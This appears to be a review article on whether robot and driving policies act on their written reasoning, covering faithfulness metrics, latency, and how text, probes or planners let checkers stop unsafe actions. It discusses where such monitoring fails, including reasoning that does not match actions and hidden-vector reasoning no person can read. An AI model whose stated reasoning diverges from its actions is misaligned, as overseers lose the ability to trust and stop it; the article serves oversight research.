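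With TRUST, movements in the stated direction rose to 14.0% and movements against it fell to 10.4%. More accurate text will agree with the robot's movements more often even if it doesn't influence them, and the total share of chunks with finger movement barely changed, so these results don't necessarily mean that the robot had begun to follow its text.

### How the results fit together

The two studies tested the same model and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. One reason is that Trinh and colleagues measured the 47.8-point recovery with a wrong instruction, while *When Reasoning Helps Action* always used the correct one. The comparable figure from Trinh and colleagues is the 20.8-point loss when the text was wrong but the instruction was correct.

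That loss was on LIBERO-Goal alone, so a mixture of tasks should show a smaller effect. If the 100 episodes came evenly from the four suites, the forty-task results would predict an average loss of

(19.3 + 6.2 + 4.7 + 3.2) / 4 ≈ 8.4 points

In the Stanford study, changing object identities instead raised success by 1 point (95% interval −5 to +7). The choice of tasks therefore explains much of the difference between the studies, but perhaps not all of it.

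The edits also differed. Trinh and colleagues replaced the object names throughout the text at every decision. The Stanford researchers changed only one type of claim and made no edit where the text had no claim of that type. They also used the version of the policy that had gone through reinforcement learning, and Trinh and colleagues may have used a different one.

The effect of an edit seems to depend especially on what it changes. *When Reasoning Helps Action* summarizes an earlier version of the Melbourne study as finding that DeepThinkVLA was sensitive to object names but not to sentence order, spatial words or coherence. This agrees with the Stanford results for spatial claims and gibberish. It could also explain why TRUST didn't raise success. The object identities in DeepThinkVLA's text were already correct 94.4% of the time, and TRUST did not improve them. TRUST mainly corrected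 claims about the grasp and the next action, which the policy may hardly use.

The outcome measures would also detect different things. Success at the original task falls when the robot goes for the wrong object, but it can stay the same when the gripper closes a little late, even though a gripper command changes in both cases.

On this reading, DeepThinkVLA gets some information about which object to act on from its reasoning text, but does not follow the text as a series of commands. The best check would be to run both sets of edits on LIBERO-Goal with the same version of the model and record which object the robot approaches as well as whether it succeeds.

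### Corrected reasoning in a driving policy

The Stanford researchers found a clearer response in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy with 10 billion parameters. In one scene, its written reasoning was to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, but the car was turning left and faced a yellow arrow. When the researchers replaced this text with a correct version, the car slowed toward a stop, and the error in its planned path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 meters.

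TRUST raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%. The main safety result comes from 300 simulated scenes, out of 888, in which the uncorrected policy had strayed more than 30 meters from the recorded human path. The number of these scenes with a collision fell from 46 (15.3%) to 32 (10.7%). The percentages for all 888 scenes imply a smaller overall drop, from 144 to 136, which *When Reasoning Helps Action* does not count as statistically significant. They also imply that collisions in the other 588 scenes rose from 98 to 104.

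Correcting the text probably helped in the difficult scenes, and on balance Alpamayo appears to act on its text more than DeepThinkVLA does. But the model that guided the corrections had learned from Claude's judgments, so the corrected text contained information from outside the policy. As with corrections from people, the result shows that better text can help, but not that the policy's own text helps.

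### When a reasoning text is faithful

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action. Reasoning can have either property without the other. For example, learning to write explanations might improve a driving policy's performance even if the policy plans its path from the image without using the explanations.

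Their definition of faithfulness is stricter than mere use of the text. They describe a driving policy as a chain:

image → scene description → justification → maneuver → path

In a fully faithful policy, each step depends only on the one before it, a property that has been called mechanistic faithfulness. If a researcher changes the written maneuver from "keep lane" to "turn right", the path must turn right, whatever the image shows.

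DeepThinkVLA fails this standard. If its actions depended only on its text, swapping the instruction while keeping the text correct would not have hurt its performance, which fell from 97.3% to 59.3%. But few useful robots could pass, because text like "move left" doesn't specify how many centimeters, so the policy also needs the image. Under a more practical standard, the text would determine what the robot does and the image would determine how.

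Because interventions are hard to use as a training objective, Foutter and colleagues measure consistency instead. They check five links, including whether the scene description matches the image and whether the path carries out the stated maneuver. With *R*ᵢ equal to 1 if link *i* is consistent and 0 otherwise,

consistency = *R*₁ · *R*₂ · *R*₃ · *R*₄ · *R*₅

so one bad link makes the whole text inconsistent. Their proof shows that a faithful policy must be consistent, given perfect checks. The reverse isn't true, since a policy can compute its path from the image and write an explanation that happens to match.

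The researchers compared two versions of Alpamayo, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it, on 200 driving scenes. A person judged which version's written reasoning was better, and the researchers separately measured which version planned a path closer to the human driver's. The later version often planned better even when its written reasoning was no better or was worse. Driving can therefore improve without the written reasoning improving, although this comparison doesn't show whether either version used its written reasoning.

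The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic, Pinocchio, to judge the five links, using labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the clear cases, depending on the link. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of the same driving policy with different rewards, and tested the resulting policies on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. All the training scenes came from the United States.

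| Reward | Average path error (m) | Fully consistent texts |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Sensitivity to swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Agreement with reference reasoning and path | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Accurate path and consistency, judged by Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Rewarding consistency made the texts much more consistent than rewarding accuracy alone did, and raised the path error by about 4%. But Gemini both labeled Pinocchio's training data and judged the final texts, so the policy may partly have learned to meet Gemini's standards.

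The closest thing to an intervention is the reward for sensitivity to swapped reasoning, which favors a policy that becomes less confident in its path when its reasoning is replaced with text for a different maneuver. This reward hardly improved consistency beyond what a reward for accurate paths achieved, which suggests that using the text and writing consistent text are separate skills. Foutter and colleagues did not edit the finished policies' reasoning, so we don't know whether training with Pinocchio made the path depend on it.

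The researchers instead changed the image, using Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 scenes and to judge whether each policy's text and path responded. The Pinocchio policy's text responded correctly in 18.2% of scenes and its path in 31.8%. The text and path responded consistently with each other in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes against three.

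Scored separately, the path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes and the text in 12, so in at least nine scenes the path responded appropriately to a hazard that the text had not handled correctly. In those scenes, at least, the response must have come mainly from the image. The images were artificial and the car did not drive through the scenes, so the rates are weak evidence about real roads.

### Measuring faithfulness by cutting the text short

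A simpler measure comes from Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, a method for speeding up ECoT policies. They let the policy write only the first *i* steps of its reasoning, force it to produce an action *A*ᵢ, and compare this with the action *A* that follows the full text:

*AF*ᵢ = Σⱼ |*A*ᵢⱼ − *A*ⱼ|

The sum is over the numbers that make up an action, such as the change in the gripper's position. A large distance means the remaining reasoning would have changed the action, which they interpret as a sign of faithfulness.

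On LIBERO, the policy's action when it wrote no reasoning was fairly close to its action after the full reasoning. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the policy's origin in OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning.

Another explanation is that the complete text changes the action only a little, while text cut off halfway disrupts the policy. The policies were fine-tuned without reasoning dropout, so they were not trained to act on unfinished text during that stage. A high score could therefore reflect the unfamiliar input as much as dependence on the missing steps.

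The measure also does not account for whether the action changes in a sensible direction. Gibberish changed more of DeepThinkVLA's gripper commands than deleting the text did, which could be mistaken for faithfulness under a measure based only on distance. Comparing the change with what the missing text specified, such as "move left", would give a more meaningful score.

Fast ECoT reuses recent reasoning because much of it stays the same from one moment to the next. In the labeled BridgeData recordings, 8.4% of the plan changed at each step on average. The fastest version acts immediately on stored text while the model updates that text in the background. Its faithfulness scores were generally lower than ordinary ECoT's, probably because the text lagged behind the action. Yet it succeeded in 77.5% of LIBERO trials, compared with 70.3% for ordinary ECoT, and took about 0.7 seconds per step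 instead of 5.0. On a real arm, its success rate was 70%, compared with 64% for ordinary ECoT.

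## What can be inspected once the reasoning is no longer written

Developers have a reason to drop the written reasoning, because producing it slows the robot. On an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, Chen and colleagues measured 0.3 to 0.5 actions per second for ECoT, compared with 3 to 4 for a VLA of the same architecture that writes no reasoning. ECoT therefore takes two or three seconds to respond to a change in front of the robot. A faster data-center card and compiled software raised its rate to between 1 and 1.2 actions per second, about a third of the rate without text.

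The policies that Lu and colleagues trained are faster, but the one that reasons explicitly is still slower than the one that doesn't. On LIBERO, TacitVLA takes 147 milliseconds to produce an action after it receives an image, and the explicit-reasoning policy takes 495. Each decision produces five movements, which the robot carries out in 250 milliseconds, so only TacitVLA can have the next five ready in time. If the two policies succeed about equally often, most developers will choose the faster one, and people supervising the robot will no longer get a written sentence describing what it is about to do.

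### Writing while the arm moves

One compromise is to compute the action first and write the text while the robot carries it out. Lu and colleagues give the resulting delay between image and action as

latency = *T*_action + max(0, *T*_reason − *T*_exec)

*T*_action is the time to compute the action, *T*_reason the time to write the text, and *T*_exec the time the robot spends moving. Writing the text delays the next decision only if the writing finishes after the movement does, and the delay equals the extra time.

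All times in the table are in milliseconds. Lu and colleagues timed this schedule only on the memory benchmarks, so the last-column values for LIBERO and driving come from applying their formula to the explicit-reasoning policy's writing times.

| Benchmark | Action | Writing | Movement | Latency, text first | Latency, text during movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME counting | 127 | 93 | 800 | 220 | 127 |
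| LIBERO | 147 | 345 | 250 | 495 | 242 |
| Driving | 127 | 143 | 100 | 269 | 170 |

On RoboMME, writing the text adds no delay. On LIBERO, the computer would be busy for 492 milliseconds for every 250 milliseconds of movement, so the robot would have to pause between movements or write at only some decisions. The formula gives 147 + (345 − 250) = 242 milliseconds, which is just under 250 but doesn't reflect the total computing time. In driving, computing the action alone takes longer than the simulator's 100-millisecond step.

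The table also shows how late a checker would receive the text. On RoboMME, a sentence about the current movement is complete 93 milliseconds after the movement starts, leaving about 700 milliseconds to stop it. On LIBERO, the sentence is complete 95 milliseconds after the movement ends. That may still be early enough to interrupt a subtask such as carrying a cup, which usually takes many such movements, but it is too late to stop a single quick action, such as knocking a glass off a table.

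### Six ways to deploy the policy

Suppose a person asks a robot to clear the kitchen counter while a burner is on, and the policy selects the subtask "put the towel on the stove". An ordinary ECoT policy writes this subtask before the arm moves, so a person or a program can read it and stop the robot. The alternatives preserve different parts of this safeguard.

| Deployment | What a checker can read | Before the action? | Does the action depend on it? |
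|---|---|---|---|
| No text | Images, movements and the network's activations | No text exists | – |
| Text switched on when wanted | The full reasoning, while it is on | Yes | It can, to a degree that varies by policy |
| Text written during movement | The full reasoning | No | Not the current action; later ones if the text is kept as memory |
| Old text reused | Stored reasoning from an earlier moment | Yes | It can, along with the new image |
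| Hidden-vector reasoning | Lists of numbers, or a translation of them | Yes | By design |
| Separate planner | The subtask sent to the controller | Yes | Most strongly if the controller has no other instruction |

A policy like the one in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* produces no text, so the checker sees only the arm picking up the towel, which would look the same if the robot were about to put it in the laundry. The checker can identify the subtask only from the arm's path toward the stove, perhaps a second or two before the towel arrives.

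Reasoning dropout lets the user switch the text on when wanted, and Chen and colleagues recommend it partly for that reason. If the owner has switched the text on for work near the stove, the checker gets the sentence in time, but writing it slows the robot by the full amount. Someone also has to know in advance when to switch the text on. A sensible moment would be the start of each new subtask, which is roughly when OneTwoVLA learned to write. Switching the text on also changes how the policy computes its action, so a policy that writes "put the towel in the basket" and does so might have gone to the stove with the text off.

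When a policy writes text during movement, the arm is already reaching for the towel by the time the sentence appears. A program monitoring the text could still stop the motors before the towel reaches the burner. Changing the sentence to "put the towel in the basket" would not redirect the current movement, because the action expert has no access to the text. The edit could affect later movements if the policy keeps a record of its subtasks.

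**Old text reused.** An ordinary ECoT policy writes the parts of its reasoning one after another. Fast ECoT, the method from Duan and colleagues, writes them all at once by letting each part read the *previous* moment's version of the parts before it:

*r*ᵢ(*t*) ~ p( · | *c*(*t*), *r*₁(*t* − 1), …, *r*ᵢ₋₁(*t* − 1))

Here *c*(*t*) is the instruction and the current image, and *r*ᵢ(*t*) is part *i* of the text. The action is the last part. The parts range from under 20 tokens for a gripper command to more than 120 for the list of objects, so the software starts new work as soon as a short part is done instead of waiting for the longest. This cut the time per step on LIBERO from 5.0 seconds to 2.2. The asynchronous version is faster still because it acts without waiting for the new text.

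This schedule happens to help oversight, because a new subtask enters the store before any action reads it. A checker could in principle inspect "put the towel on the stove" there and refuse to pass it on. But the stored text can be out of date. If someone moves the towel or lights the burner, the action computation has the new image while the checker still has text about the old scene. Duan and colleagues think such delays explain why the asynchronous version did worse than the synchronous one on the LIBERO suite with varied objects (75% against 83%).

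**Hidden-vector reasoning.** Some policies reason in lists of numbers before they act. *Latent Reasoning VLA* describes one, and *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) describes another. Wu, Matsushima and Ota argue that a sentence is too coarse for motor control, since a single subtask covers many action chunks and gives the policy little information about the next one. Their model produces a series of "continuous thoughts", each of which can draw on those before it, and then computes its movements from them.

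Wu and colleagues do want this reasoning to be checkable, but the checker is a second copy of the network. The copy's weights are a running average of the first network's weights. During training it receives the first network's thoughts in encoded form, *z*, and has to predict the demonstrated action from them:

L_verify = average of ‖*v*_copy(*c*, *z*) − *u*‖²

where *u* is the correct output for the flow-matching step and *v*_copy is the copy's prediction. (The noisy action and the time step that flow matching also takes as inputs are left out here.) A low loss shows that another network can use the thoughts, which is different from showing that a person could understand them. The policy performed well, raising the average score on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks, from π0.5's 58.0 to 64.0. But in the kitchen, the checker would have only a set of numbers before the arm moved,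 with nothing to mark them as being about a towel or a stove.

Translating hidden reasoning into text might help people inspect it. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) describes a vision-language model, not a robot, that translates its own hidden reasoning this way. The paper notes that hidden reasoning has no correct version in words to train against. The translation could therefore be fluent but wrong, and it would need the same testing as written reasoning.

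**A separate planner.** One model chooses the subtask and a second moves the arm, as when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 instructs Google DeepMind's VLA. The subtask passes between them as a sentence, which a checker can withhold. Of the six, this is the most reliable place to stop an action if the controller receives only the subtask, because it then has no other description of what to do. If it also receives the overall task, such as "clear the counter", it may carry on without the planner. Lu and colleagues note that when a slow planner runs beside a fast controller, the controller must either wait or act on a plan made for an earlier image.

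A readable subtask also may not reveal its consequences. *SafeInferCom* (2026), which covers checking the plans that language models write for robots, warns that reasoning may appear coherent and still lead to a plan that violates safety constraints. For example, "Put the towel next to the pan" sounds harmless unless the checker knows that the pan is on a lit burner.

### Whether unused text can still stop a robot

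The argument against dropping the text is that it removes a place to intervene. Trinh and colleagues observe that the papers introducing text-reasoning policies justify the design partly on the grounds that a person can inspect the plan and correct it. Programs can already do some of this inspection. The monitor from *When Reasoning Helps Action* uses only the camera images and the words written so far, so it doesn't need access to the policy's internals. For the driving policy Alpamayo 1.5, it caught 86.4% of the texts that the judge, Claude Opus 5, considered incorrect and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the correct ones. Per 100 texts, that means about 29 alarms, 21 of them justified, and three missed errors. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged a sample of 100 scenes instead, the monitor caught only 71.2% of the errors.

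These figures concern errors in the text, and supporters of silent policies reply that text was never a reliable safeguard if the actions ignore it. Many edits to DeepThinkVLA's reasoning left its success unchanged, which gives them some support. *Do What You Say* (2025) explains that ordinary training rewards a policy for imitating the labels and the movements but never for making the two match, so at worst the actions can pursue a different subgoal from the one in the text. When DeepThinkVLA's text called for releasing an object, its fingers closed in 23.7% of the following chunks and opened in 8.7%. A checker could not have told which of those texts referred to a later release.

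However, the reply confuses using the text to redirect a robot with using it to stop one. As Trinh and colleagues point out, rewriting the text can redirect a robot only if the action depends on the text. Stopping the robot requires only that the text predict what the arm will do. If the checker reads "put the towel on the stove" and cuts power to the arm, the towel stays off the burner whether or not the action expert ever saw those words.

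The text could match the action without causing it. In a policy like TacitVLA, both come from the backbone's representation of the same scene. If that representation favors the stove, both may reflect it, just as two thermometers in a room agree although neither affects the other. Foutter and colleagues distinguish mechanistic faithfulness from behavioral faithfulness, which researchers can assess from the texts and actions alone. Using the text to decide when to stop the robot requires only behavioral faithfulness.

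A checker that reads the robot's text needs the text to match the action in the rare unsafe cases, and an overall rate of agreement can hide failures in those cases. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 subtasks are unsafe, and that the text correctly identifies 8 of them but also wrongly describes 20 of the 990 safe subtasks as unsafe. The checker stops the robot 28 times, 8 of them correctly, and lets 2 unsafe subtasks through. Text and action agree on safety in 978 cases, or 97.8%. If the text never mentioned anything unsafe, they would agree in 990 cases, or 99%, but the checker would stop nothing. The useful measurements are therefore the share of unsafe actions named in the text in time to stop them and the share of alarms that are false.

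#### Existing measurements of agreement

No study discussed here reports those two numbers for household tasks. The closest measurements concern smaller movements. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) introduces CoRAct, a policy trained with two extra objectives. One brings the action closer to the movement described in the text, and the other brings the action's result closer to a target point marked in the camera image.

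| Agreement between text and action | Neither objective | Both objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Position error (cm) | 0.401 | 0.171 |
| Rotation error (degrees) | 0.534 | 0.420 |
| Gripper state agrees | 69.8% | 91.8% |
| Distance from the target point (pixels) | 6.0 | 0.5 |

Without the extra objectives, the gripper didn't do what the text specified about three times in ten, so even text as concrete as "close the gripper" doesn't guarantee a matching action. Agreement can evidently be trained. The target point may be the most useful part for a checker, because a program could compare it with a map of hot surfaces and stop the arm if the point fell on the burner. These measurements don't show whether the robot carries out the right subtask, since an arm can follow "move left and close the gripper" perfectly while collecting the towel to take to the stove.

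*Do What You Say* makes the robot's actions match its written plan for each subtask while the robot runs. The policy proposes several possible movements, and the method selects one whose predicted outcome fits the plan. This makes a stop based on the plan more trustworthy, since a robot that reliably does what it has written will rarely reach the stove without first writing that it will. But the robot must write the text before it acts, which loses the time that other policies save by not writing out their reasoning.

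The driving results suggest that a checker couldn't assume from a sentence about braking that the car was about to slow down appreciably. In the 300 difficult scenes where *When Reasoning Helps Action* corrected Alpamayo's text, the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed lost after them rose from 8.4 to 24.0 meters per second. If these totals are sums over all the statements, the car slowed by an average of about 3 or 4 millimeters per second after each one. This may be because many of the statements came while the car was already stopping or stationary.

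### Reading the subtask inside the network

If a policy writes nothing, researchers can try to recover its subtask from its activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. The usual tool is a linear probe, which *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) applies to π0.5 as a lightweight monitor. For the activations *z* at one layer, the probe computes

estimate = *w* · *z* + *b*

where training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the estimate matches a known label. This is a single multiplication and sum for each label, so it adds almost nothing to the latency and is available before the arm moves.

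*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) comes closest to reading a subtask. It trains probes to predict facts about the scene and the task from OpenVLA's hidden-layer activations at the same moment, using ten LIBERO tasks. Small programs in the simulator supply the labels, such as whether the bowl is on the table, whether the robot has grasped it and whether the robot *should* move toward it.

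The label describes what the robot should do next, and the policy receives the instruction as input, so a probe could score well by decoding which bowl the person asked for. For oversight, a checker needs to know where *this* robot is about to go, including when it is wrong. A fair test would use episodes in which the arm reaches for the wrong object and check whether the probe identifies that object beforehand.

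Physical quantities may be easier to read than subtasks. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) show that representations exist from which a linear probe can recover how such a quantity will change under a proposed series of movements. In the kitchen, the quantity could be the distance between the towel and the burner. A program could use that prediction to reject the movements without a written description of them. The result does not establish how well a given robot's network provides such a representation.

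*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes MIND, a method that starts without a fixed list of labels. MIND trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A monitor checks these features for signs of failure, and a separate language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes a note to explain them. The note restores a readable explanation, but a model other than the robot policy wrote it, so its accuracy also needs checking.

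Finding a subtask in the activations doesn't prove that the action depends on it, and the same is true of finding one in written reasoning. Probes are also narrower than written reasoning, because a probe for "move toward the stove" requires labeled examples of robots doing that, and a probe can't detect a hazard that nobody thought to label.

A policy trained with reasoning supervision offers a more flexible way to inspect it, because its backbone learned to put what it represents into words. TacitVLA can still write its reasoning after each action, and Lu and colleagues suggest this could make driving policies easier to interpret, though they leave that to future work. In one of the few examples they print, a failed LIBERO episode, the robot had to put a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket. It picked up the soup and never put it down, and at five successive points TacitVLA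 wrote that the robot was holding the soup. The action expert did not read this text, but a checker could have used it to see that the robot was stuck.

One episode can't show how often that happens. To find out, researchers could give such a policy tasks with a tempting but forbidden subtask, like the towel and the stove, and let it write while it moves. They would then count how many of the forbidden subtasks appeared in the text while there was still time to stop the arm.
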